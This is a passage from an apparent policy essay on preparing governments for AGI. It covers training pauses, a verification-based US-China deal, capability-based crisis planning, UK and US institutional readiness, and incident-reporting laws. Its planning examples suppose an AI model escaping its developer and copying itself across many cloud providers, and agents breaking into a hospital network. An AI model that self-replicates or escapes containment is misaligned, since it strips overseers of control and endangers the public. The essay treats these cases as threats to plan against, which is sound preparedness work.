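OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of a four-month lead, and covered only part of its work. A developer can take pauses like these even if its competitors don't. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for refusing them, though it is a much better reason for not promising to stop alone for a year.

These calculations assume that the rival progresses independently at a steady pace. If it mostly copies the leader's methods, it may slow when the leader stops publishing or releasing models. If AI starts to speed up the rival's research, the rival could catch up sooner. If the rival steals the leader's weights, L immediately falls to zero, so a pause is useful only if the weights are secure.

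### What an extra year would be worth

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A year after building a model that can handle 16-hour tasks, developers would have one that can handle 128-hour tasks, or more than three weeks of full-time work. If they halted development for that year, everyone would spend it preparing for the 16-hour model instead of dealing with the 128-hour one.

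If the leader alone stopped, a rival four months behind would go from a horizon of 8 hours to 64 hours by the end of the year, while the leader would still be at 16 hours.

The factor by which AI ability grows in a year depends heavily on its doubling time. A doubling time of three months gives a factor of 16. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, use seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, which give about 3.3 and 5.3. When progress is faster, waiting an extra year allows more preparation but also gives up more ability, so supporters and opponents of waiting can cite the same figures.

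An extra year would also help governments catch up. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028 instead of 2027, a government writing its plan in November 2026 could still start work on its testing team and emergency law in time, based on the invented lead times used earlier. It would have to begin work on the law by January 2027, and its retraining scheme would still be late.

Delaying development by a year doesn't guarantee a year of progress on safety. Some failures appear only in stronger models, so researchers can't study them during a halt. Factories might also keep making chips, which would let developers move unusually fast once the halt ends. Anyone proposing a year's delay should therefore explain how people would use the time and whether chip production would slow too.

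### Proposals for slowing down together

In an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked governments to control how fast frontier AI develops. These employees are well placed to notice dangerous progress, and government rules could restrain competing companies when no single company can. The letter's weakest premise is probably that governments could set a sensible pace while knowing so little about what happens inside the companies. Fist and colleagues examined the letter's claims for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI R&D. They thought it less clear how far this would accelerate AI's abilities or create severe risks. To check compliance, governments would need access to training records and computing facilities, including those of foreign developers.

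Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic also called for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing in its assessment of Claude's cyber incidents.

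The most doubtful assumption behind a coordinated slowdown is that companies would keep to a shared pace when each could gain by going faster. Evaluators with good access could probably tell whether a large training run had stopped. They would have more trouble finding a smaller project that staff had hidden from them, and they would know nothing about a company that had not let them in. Companies might also need the government's permission to agree on a slowdown, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

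In a narrower proposal from the Institute for Progress, Fist and colleagues would have governments set thresholds for when automated AI R&D becomes severely risky. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. For example, a company might move half the chips it uses for automating research to security work and serving customers.

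They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, because governments might implement it badly. They therefore propose only preparatory measures for now. They want any intervention to have few downsides if the danger turns out not to be real, to affect only development that could cause serious, irreversible harm, and to avoid putting careful developers at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies.

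Sceptics would probably find this the easiest of the proposals to accept, but it relies on telling risky research from safe research. A team that builds an AI agent to find flaws in another model may also learn how to build a better research agent. An inspector can check whether a cluster is switched off far more easily than whether the experiments on it are mainly about safety, and a company would have a strong incentive to relabel its favourite projects as safety research.

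### Plan A and an agreement with China

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, describes year by year until 2040 what might happen if the United States made only good choices while other countries pursued their own interests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains it and presents it as a wish list rather than a forecast.

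The plan depends on a joint American and Chinese system for regulating AI. The two governments would first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which need enormous amounts of power. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres that each side could inspect, with technology to monitor what the chips were doing.

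Neither government would have to trust the other, because each could see almost all of the other's computing. The AI Futures Project thinks China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and because, being behind, it would be better off with an enforced tie.

Plan A would slow AI without stopping it for good. Alexander points out that arms agreements tend to break down, that chips and algorithms keep improving, and that a government could use its hidden 1.5% to train a dangerous military system. The AI Futures Project calculates that such training would take more than a decade. The two countries would therefore need to get what they wanted from the agreement within a decade or two.

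That calculation is sensitive to seemingly small errors in the estimate of how many chips inspectors miss. A country that owned four million chips could hide 60,000 if inspectors missed 1.5%, and 240,000 if they missed 6%. If the time needed fell in proportion to the number of chips, having four times as many would cut a decade to two and a half years, though the real relationship is surely more complicated.

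The timetable is an even bigger problem. Alexander, who has recommended grants for groups developing the monitoring technology, estimates that it is one to two years away. Work that began in July 2026 would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the agreement might be needed before anyone could verify it properly. The two governments could start with cruder checks, such as counting chips and stationing inspectors in the largest data centres, but these would reveal much less about how each side was using its chips.

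The most doubtful political premise may be that the United States would accept an enforced tie. A tie may suit China because it is behind, but the United States would have to give up its lead. To agree, an American president would have to believe that the danger of continuing the race was worse than losing that lead.

### The case for not slowing down

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the danger without limiting the pace of AI or trying to win the race. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would have less to gain from attacking, even if it got ahead for a while. The proposal draws on the Cold War, when some strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

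The main advantage of AGI Rideout is that it needs no agreement with China and therefore no way to verify one. Many of its defences would also be useful if AGI took decades to arrive. Its most doubtful premise is that defences can keep up without a slowdown. If AI task horizons doubled every four months, they would double 15 times during a five-year military programme, although task horizons are only a rough guide to military danger. The strategy also seems to offer less protection against a model that escapes its own developer, since deterring a foreign government doesn't stop the model.

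A more general objection to slowing down is that it could delay medicines and give governments powers they never give back. These worries are reasonable, and a sceptic who holds them and applies the cost-loss rule should oppose a year-long halt. The same sceptic could still support a two-week pause after a model escapes its containment, because the pause would do far less harm.

The US administration's objection is broader. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump rejected global regulation and "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

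That position assumes that a lead makes the United States safer than a slowdown would. This is plausible if the main danger is a foreign government with more powerful AI. It is much less plausible if the main danger is losing control of AI, because the leading country may be the first to lose control. Because the administration proposes no limit, there would be no compliance to verify, and the public would depend on the companies to manage the risks.

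The administration is nevertheless talking to China. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

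The channel could be valuable even if it never leads to a slowdown. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for a state attack. A quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation, provided the company had noticed what its agents were doing.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds still technically counts as involved.

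None of these announced measures limits training or counts chips. The two countries are still arguing over American restrictions on advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. Xi has been urging other countries to adopt open-source AI and has proposed that the BRICS group of emerging economies form a shared community for it. This could give poorer countries cheaper access to the technology, but it would also make a later halt harder, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

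## Building what a government must be able to do

A government may have to act when a company can't or won't stop its own AI system. Besides a law that lets a minister order a shutdown, it needs people who know which data centres are running the system, can reach their operators outside working hours, and can check afterwards that the system has stopped. A government's ability to meet a stated target in a crisis is usually called a state capability. No government can build every capability it might want, so planners need a way to choose.

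### Five problems that pull against one another

In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five problems that AGI would create for US national security:

- A country could suddenly gain a decisive new weapon.
- AGI could shift the balance of power between countries more slowly, through their economies as well as their armed forces.
- People without expertise could make weapons of mass destruction.
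- AI systems could act on their own in ways that threaten global security.
- The race to build AGI could make war more likely, even if nobody wins it.

Mitre and Predd didn't try to forecast whether or when AGI would arrive. Their main advice was to avoid preparing so hard for one problem that another gets worse. A US government project modelled on the Manhattan Project might keep America ahead but push China into a race. A moratorium would reduce the danger from uncontrollable AI, but it might let another country get ahead and use the technology to build weapons.

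A planner can look for these conflicts by writing down how each proposed measure would affect all five problems. Mitre's own minimum does fairly well on this test. He wants officials to know what the best models can do and the government's cyber operators to experiment with them. Better understanding of AI among officials seems unlikely to worsen any of the five problems, though a rival might mistake the operators' experiments for a military build-up.

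None of the five is mainly about a government using AGI against its own citizens. A plan based only on this list could make the state much stronger without adding any limits on what it may do.

### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they worked badly against COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem with AI because experts disagree so much about what is coming. They propose that governments instead work out what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which is most likely.

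For decades, defence planners have drawn up a library of scenarios and a list of capabilities, then rated each capability in each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues build their scenario library from four classes of threat, choosing three either-or distinctions, or axes, for each.

| Class of threat | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or widespread | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself |
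| Concentration of power | Somebody intends the outcome or nobody does | The user is authorised or not | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Concentrated or widespread |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not | Concentrated or widespread | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three axes give eight combinations, so a full library would have 32 scenarios. The pilot had 28 or 29 (the paper gives both numbers). If several scenarios fit one combination, the planners choose the most severe one.

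The axes make it harder to fill the library with whatever worries people most at the time. In the 2000s, US officials based their national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the list leaned heavily toward terrorism too. Somebody still has to choose the axes, so some bias remains, but critics can see where it came in.

Each of the 65 capabilities pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "compute". Naming the target is useful because a government that can make a company withdraw a product may still be unable to find stolen copies of the model.

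The planners then rate each pair in each scenario on five criteria.

| Criterion | Possible ratings | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes or no | Whether the crisis creates a need for this capability |
| Deployable | Yes or no | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time |
| Necessary | Yes or no | Whether the response would fail without it |
| Effectiveness | 1 to 3 | 1 means it makes no visible difference; 3 means it changes the course of the crisis |
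| Externalities | 1 to 3 | 1 means it costs only money and effort; 3 means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger |

The scales are coarse because, with few raters, a reliable ranking is more useful than precise scores that would change with different raters. Raters write down their reasons before choosing a score, so readers can tell whether two raters disagreed about the crisis or only about what counts as a 2.

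### One capability in two crises

Timing makes the ratings harder than they look. In a hypothetical case, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers at midnight. The developer notices at 4 a.m. and tells the government at 6 a.m., when three cloud providers are already hosting copies. The number of providers reaches ten by noon and 30 a day later, some of them abroad.

Raters assess the government's ability to contain compute, which here means ordering providers to cut the system off. They look for the earliest moment when the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and it could reach its target. The need exists at midnight, but the government does not know about it until 6 a.m., so raters judge effectiveness, necessity and externalities as of 6 a.m.

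Raters judge separately whether the government could improvise the cut-off. They look at the last moment before the cut-off would become less effective or more harmful. If that moment is noon, a government with no legal power, no list of providers and no contacts has six hours to obtain all three. It almost certainly can't, so the capability needs preparation.

In the second crisis, criminals run a downloaded model on thousands of hacked home computers and use it to attack hospitals. These ratings are invented.

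| | Escaped model on rented computers | Criminals' model on home computers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (1 national, 2 global catastrophe, 3 existential) | 2 | 1 |
| Applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Effectiveness | 3: stops every copy if the order comes early | 2: stops some, while others move to new machines |
| Necessary | Yes: nobody else can reach the copies | No: hospitals can disconnect and restore their backups |
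| Externalities | 2: other customers lose service, but they were in danger too | 3: thousands of households in little danger lose their internet |
| Deployable without preparation | No | No |

A government then needs a decision rule to turn the ratings into priorities. Each rule in the pilot is a set of conditions that a capability must meet.

| Rule | Conditions | Escaped model | Home computers |
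|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, in existential scenarios only | Fail | Fail |

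A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. With only these two scenarios, the cut-off would score 0.5 under the no-regret rule.

Changing one rating can change which rules a power passes. If the cloud computers also held the records of every hospital in a region, a rater might raise the externalities of stopping the escaped model from 2 to 3. Cutting off the computers would then fail the no-regret and decisive-only rules but still pass as load-bearing. The government would have no substitute for a power that could do lasting damage. It should probably build that power anyway, and spend at least as much effort on the rules for using it.

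### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They did the ratings themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. The results are tentative, as they acknowledge.

Mobilising institutions and joint action with other countries ranked highest under most rules. If a proper study confirms this, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. Two steps that need few resources would be to name a lead agency for each type of crisis and to check that officials already know the people they would need at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators.

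The decisive-only rule gave a very different ranking. Mobilising institutions passed in about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing a deployed system passed in about nine (32%). Coordination helps in most crises but rarely decides the outcome. A government that ranked capabilities only by how often they help could end up good at coordination but unable to shut down an AI system.

The most demanding scenarios involved loss of control, and in some of these, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and impossible to replace. Suppose a government has all 12, and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is 0.9^12, or 28%. To get to 90% overall, each would have to work about 99% of the time. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since a response with one part missing would usually still do some good. But it suggests that spreading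 a small budget over 12 half-built capabilities is a poor idea if a crisis requires all of them.

Governments are also worse at improvising for loss of control and concentration of power than for biological threats and cyberattacks, where health and security agencies already exist. The pilot measured how often a scenario called for a capability that a competent government couldn't put together in time. The share was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks.

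In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", no capability was indispensable. Either the pilot left out the capability that would matter, or the problem builds up too gradually for an emergency response to fix.

The method's biggest weakness is that it counts every scenario equally, so one with a 1 in 10 chance has as much influence as one with a 1 in a million chance. Mengesha and colleagues accept this because weighting scenarios by probability would require the predictions they want to avoid. But the choice of scenarios still implicitly weights the results. Their ratings also measure only the need for a capability, not its price or whether a particular government already has it. One answer is to use the method to find candidate capabilities and the cost-loss rule to decide whether to build the expensive ones.

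Doing the whole exercise properly would take only about a year of one person's work. With 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, there are 1,820 pairs to rate, which would take 1,820 hours if three people each spent 20 minutes on every pair. It would be harder to find experts who know enough about both AI and emergency powers, and to have them repeat the ratings when the scenarios go out of date. American officials were still using their scenarios from the 2000s long after the threats had changed.

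### How ready the UK is

The UK has one of the better systems for this kind of planning. Its National Capabilities Assessment tests whether the government could respond to an emergency, whatever the cause. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for weaknesses in the assessment.

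The risk assessment that comes before it is less suited to AI. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. (The sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the current rules may differ.) The likelihood floor shouldn't exclude much, since even an estimated chance of AI catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 a year would be ten times the floor.

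The two-year horizon is a bigger problem. With the hypothetical lead times used earlier, officials who first consider a risk two years ahead are already too late to have a retraining scheme ready. The horizon suits floods and strikes, where the government mostly needs to prepare existing services.

The UK's risk register lists AI as a chronic risk, one that makes other problems worse over time, rather than one that could cause a sudden emergency. That leaves the National Capabilities Assessment as the only current route for preparing for an acute AI crisis. The Cabinet Office led the assessment in 2026, but no department is responsible for working out what the whole government would need to be able to do about AI.

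In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds, including a fast "Take-off" and a "Slow Burn". It focuses more on what those worlds would be like than on what the government would have to do in them. Mengesha and colleagues compared it with their own library of crises and found that every crisis in the library could happen in at least two of the five worlds. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because they did the coding themselves and gave half credit for a weaker version of a crisis. Only about 14% of the library fit the Slow Burn world, so if AI progresses slowly, much of what the library calls for won't be needed by 2030.

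The UK's strongest asset is the AI Security Institute. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the American centre's $10 million annual budget at about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, which would make the Institute's roughly $80 million. That money pays for work like the Institute's Zero Energy cyber range. But the Institute can't demand access to a model or shut one down, so another part of government would have to handle containment.

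### How ready the United States is

Most of the world's frontier developers are American, so the United States can do more than any other country to prepare for AGI. It was not well prepared for the models released earlier in 2026 that could carry out large cyberattacks on their own. The Institute for Progress reports that the White House hastily put together a task force, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

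The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should have given warning. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Several people have estimated the resources it has or needs.

| Amount per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's allocation from Congress for 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus that year's share of a loan from a government technology fund |
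| $26 million | A limited centre that runs basic tests, by the Institute for Progress's estimate |
| $27–28 million | The White House's request for 2027 |
| About $80 million | The UK's institute |
| $84 million | A centre that could carry out every task in the administration's AI Action Plan |
| $850 million | The same share of government spending as in the UK |

The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, describes the $10 million as part of $55 million for AI work at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The Institute for Progress allows $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. That is very few people for a centre that has to test American and Chinese models, write standards and brief the rest of the government.

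The 2027 budget request would help. It would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, though it would also cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). There seems to be little disagreement that CAISI needs more funding. In January the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

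Money would not solve the centre's other problems. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that White House staff had asked the centre to report to them informally.

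Defenders of the move hope it will give the testers more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Outsiders can't tell which side is right because the centre no longer publishes its results. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would establish the centre in law, and a House committee advanced it in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A statute could fix the centre's duties and require it to publish its results, so that the next administration couldn't change these requirements by renaming the centre and making a few transfers.

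The Super Intelligence Force, which Donald Trump announced on October 4, 2026, now sits above the centre. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has senior members from across the government but no disclosed budget. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The deadline is February 1, 2027 if counted from the announcement, though it can move.

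The Force could become the lead body that the pilot's results support. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said in an interview that it was looking at how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait", he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards and that the government be able to verify and enforce compliance.

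But the Force's charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI's risks, and it calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". If the government has no legal power to order a cloud provider to cut off an escaped model, a review limited to existing powers can't create one. If Congress only started drafting a law granting that power in February 2027 and needed two years, the government would have it in early 2029. That would be soon enough if AGI arrives in the 2030s, but far too late if it arrives when the AI Futures Project forecasts.

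The Justice Department created its own task force on October 13 and announced it on November 5. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) names Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss as its leaders. According to the National Law Review, the task force will organise the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, keep its offices from interfering with each other's work, recommend priorities, and write guidance on prosecutions. It will also deal with Clayton's Force and absorb an earlier AI task force. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

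All this should help against criminals and foreign spies who misuse AI, but much less against a system that escapes without anyone breaking the law. The task force may also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open AI cases, which the National Law Review predicts will slow some investigations.

Congress has told the military to look further ahead. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 called for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon by April 1, 2026, to study where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI, and to recommend how the armed forces should adopt and control it. Like the Force, the committee is meant to produce analysis. None of the tasks announced for these bodies includes cutting off a dangerous system within hours, the kind of containment the pilot found decisive.

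### The Institute for Progress's 23 measures

Fist and colleagues list 23 things the United States could do, in seven areas, to prepare for automated AI R&D. The doubts in the last column aren't theirs.

| Area | Aim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Let the government and the public see how far companies have automated their research | Companies may disclose only what flatters them |
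| State capacity | Help the government understand automated research and respond to it | It depends on money and staff that CAISI doesn't have |
| Risk management | Reduce the risks while speeding up defensive and commercial uses of AI | Defensive tools often help attackers too |
| Verification | Develop technology for checking agreements between parties that distrust each other | It may not be ready in time |
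| Resilience | Help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption | Hospitals and utilities replace equipment slowly |
| Competition with China | Extend the US lead, to buy time and bargaining power | China may respond by racing harder |
| Diplomacy | Keep international cooperation possible | Efforts to extend the US lead may undermine it |

The last two rows contain the conflict that Mitre warned about. Fist and colleagues see a larger lead as leverage in negotiations, which is reasonable if China believes the United States would use that lead to make a deal. But if China expects to be permanently inferior, the same measures give it a reason to refuse a deal. An administration that adopted all 23 would have to decide how to present them together.

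The transparency measures, for example, would take few resources and be useful in many futures. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how AI progress works, as they once did. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail. Fist and colleagues argue that the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general facts, so publication would mainly inform everybody else. They would keep publication voluntary and limit legal duties to how companies manage their risks.

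Voluntary disclosure is probably the right place to start, but it is weakest when it matters most, because a company whose research had just sped up fivefold would have an unusually good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show that even a cooperative company withholds the most informative evidence.

### Income and taxes if AI displaces workers

Economic preparations are among the slowest to make, and it's still unclear how much support people will need. A government can wait for signs of job displacement before it starts making payments, but by then it has to have up-to-date figures on which occupations are losing work, a payment system that can reach people within weeks, and a law that states when the payments begin.

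Tax belongs in the same plan because the sums involved are so large. Suppose AI takes over the work of three million people who each earned $50,000, or $150 billion a year in total. If the government taxed those wages at 30%, it would lose $45 billion a year in revenue. Replacing 60% of the lost pay would cost another $90 billion, bringing the total to $135 billion. If AI does the work for a fifth of the old cost, employers would save $120 billion, so even a 100% tax on those savings would leave the government $15 billion short.

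If half of the workers soon find jobs that pay as well as their old ones, the bill falls to $67.5 billion, and a 56% tax on the savings would cover it. These sums leave out economic growth, lower prices and the AI companies' profits, all of which would help. They also leave out the possibility that the profits end up abroad, a serious worry for countries without a frontier developer. Nobody can know in advance how quickly people will find other work, and that seems to matter more than the exact tax rate.

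In April 2026, OpenAI proposed measures including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth and a tax system that relies less on wages and more on capital. The fund would need to be enormous to pay people much. A fund of $100 billion that earned 5% a year could pay each American about $15 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, it would need nearly $7 trillion. A critic could fairly argue that AI companies have an interest in proposals that cost them little for many years. Taxing capital more heavily would raise money sooner, but it could also discourage useful investment or drive it abroad.

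An if-then commitment suits this problem fairly well. A government could pass a law now that makes support more generous once employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 5% further than in other occupations for two quarters in a row (both numbers are invented). Sceptics who expect no such fall should expect the law to cost little, since it would rarely pay out. The law could also pay out for the wrong reason, for example if a recession happened to hit office work first, but that would be a fairly harmless mistake because the money would go to people who had just lost their jobs.

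Retraining is harder to get right. A four-year scheme that began in 2027 might teach people skills that AI acquires by 2029. Governments may do better to fund research into which displaced workers find new jobs, and general help such as moving costs, before paying for a million places on any particular course.

### Limits on the government's own use of AI

A government that can cut off the computers running an escaped model can also cut off a newspaper's computers. The more of these capabilities it builds, the more it needs rules about who may use them. It needs to write those rules before anyone knows which party will be in power when a crisis comes.

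Here is an invented rule for the cut-off:

> The minister may order a computing provider to stop a named AI system for 72 hours. She must inform a duty judge within one hour. The judge may cancel the order at any time, and only the judge may extend it. The government publishes the order and its reasons within 30 days. A committee of Parliament may postpone publication once, by 90 days.

The minister can act before the judge has agreed, because an escaped model could spread during a hearing. This also gives a dishonest minister at least an hour of unlawful power. For most targets that would be tolerable, since the provider could restore the service and the owner could sue. It would be much worse on election night, so the rule might need an exception that requires a judge's consent before any order against a news organisation or political party.

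Publication matters as much as the judge, because a judge who hears only the government's side will usually believe it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Some secrecy is necessary, because a test report that explains how to get past a model's biological safeguards shouldn't be public. But officials could publish the conclusion without the method, as the UK's institute often does.

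The government's own AI systems need limits too. People who wanted to seize power or ignore a court have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of those soldiers, officers and clerks refused. If AI does the clerks' work, that obstacle may disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The pilot's axes help here because they cover cases that nobody intends. An elected government might lawfully automate its benefits, its tax collection and then parts of its policing, and find ten years later that no official understands the system well enough to overrule it.

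Legislators can test a proposed system by asking whether the head of government could use it to defy a court order. If only a staff member's refusal could prevent this, they should find out what will happen once a machine does that person's job. They might require the system to refuse certain orders, such as orders to track the government's political opponents, and have a body outside the government keep the records of what officials asked it to do. The list of forbidden orders has to be changeable, but anyone who could change it alone could get around it, so changes could require the agreement of the legislature or a court.

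In a race between states, a rival without strict limits may decide faster than a state that has them. That is a fair argument for letting the armed forces use AI quickly against missiles or cyberattacks, but a weak one for giving up court orders at home, where a few hours' delay rarely endangers the country.

Courts and legislatures will also need their own experts. A duty judge with an hour to decide whether a model has escaped can't rely only on the agency that wants it shut down. She needs a technical adviser with security clearance who works for the court. Recruiting such people takes a long time, and the court would be competing for them with the government's own testing teams.

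## Passing information and authority between companies and governments

A government can't order a shutdown until it knows one is needed, and the developer will nearly always know first. The developer's staff see a model's abilities during training and internal use, sometimes months before anyone outside the company can try it, and they keep the records of what it did. But they lack the public authority to order a cloud provider to delete stolen copies, force a rival to fix the same flaw, or have a thief arrested.

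Governments have that authority but often get information late. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government was directly involved in funding and developing earlier technologies but can see little of what happens inside AI companies.

Governments also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know who is trying to steal a model's weights, and national laboratories can test a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology against classified data. CSET therefore wants information to flow both ways, perhaps through a dedicated centre where AI companies and security agencies exchange warnings. Agencies would have to withhold anything that exposed a source, but they could share what they know about protecting secret facilities.

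### Who has to tell whom

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it accept more specific deadlines than the Act's. California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It is the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Two similar laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, take effect on January 1, 2027.

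The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of the duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

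| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives reports | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |
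| A model reaches a dangerous capability threshold | No immediate notice; signatories normally file a safety report by release | No immediate notice; public summary of risk assessments by release | As in California | As in California |
| Serious incident | Under the code, 2 days for lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
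| Stolen weights | 5 days under the code | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results |
| Dangerous internal use | No separate regular report | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | As in New York |
| What the recipient may do | Demand information, test the model, and have it restricted or withdrawn | Pass reports on; the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Pass reports on; the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York |

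No company has to tell a government promptly that a model has become dangerously capable. The closest requirement is an EU rule that gives developers two weeks to report that a model has passed 10^25 calculations, which measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do. OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, but none of the state laws would have required it to announce this before release.

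The state laws also define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It has to involve one of the following:

- Access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury.
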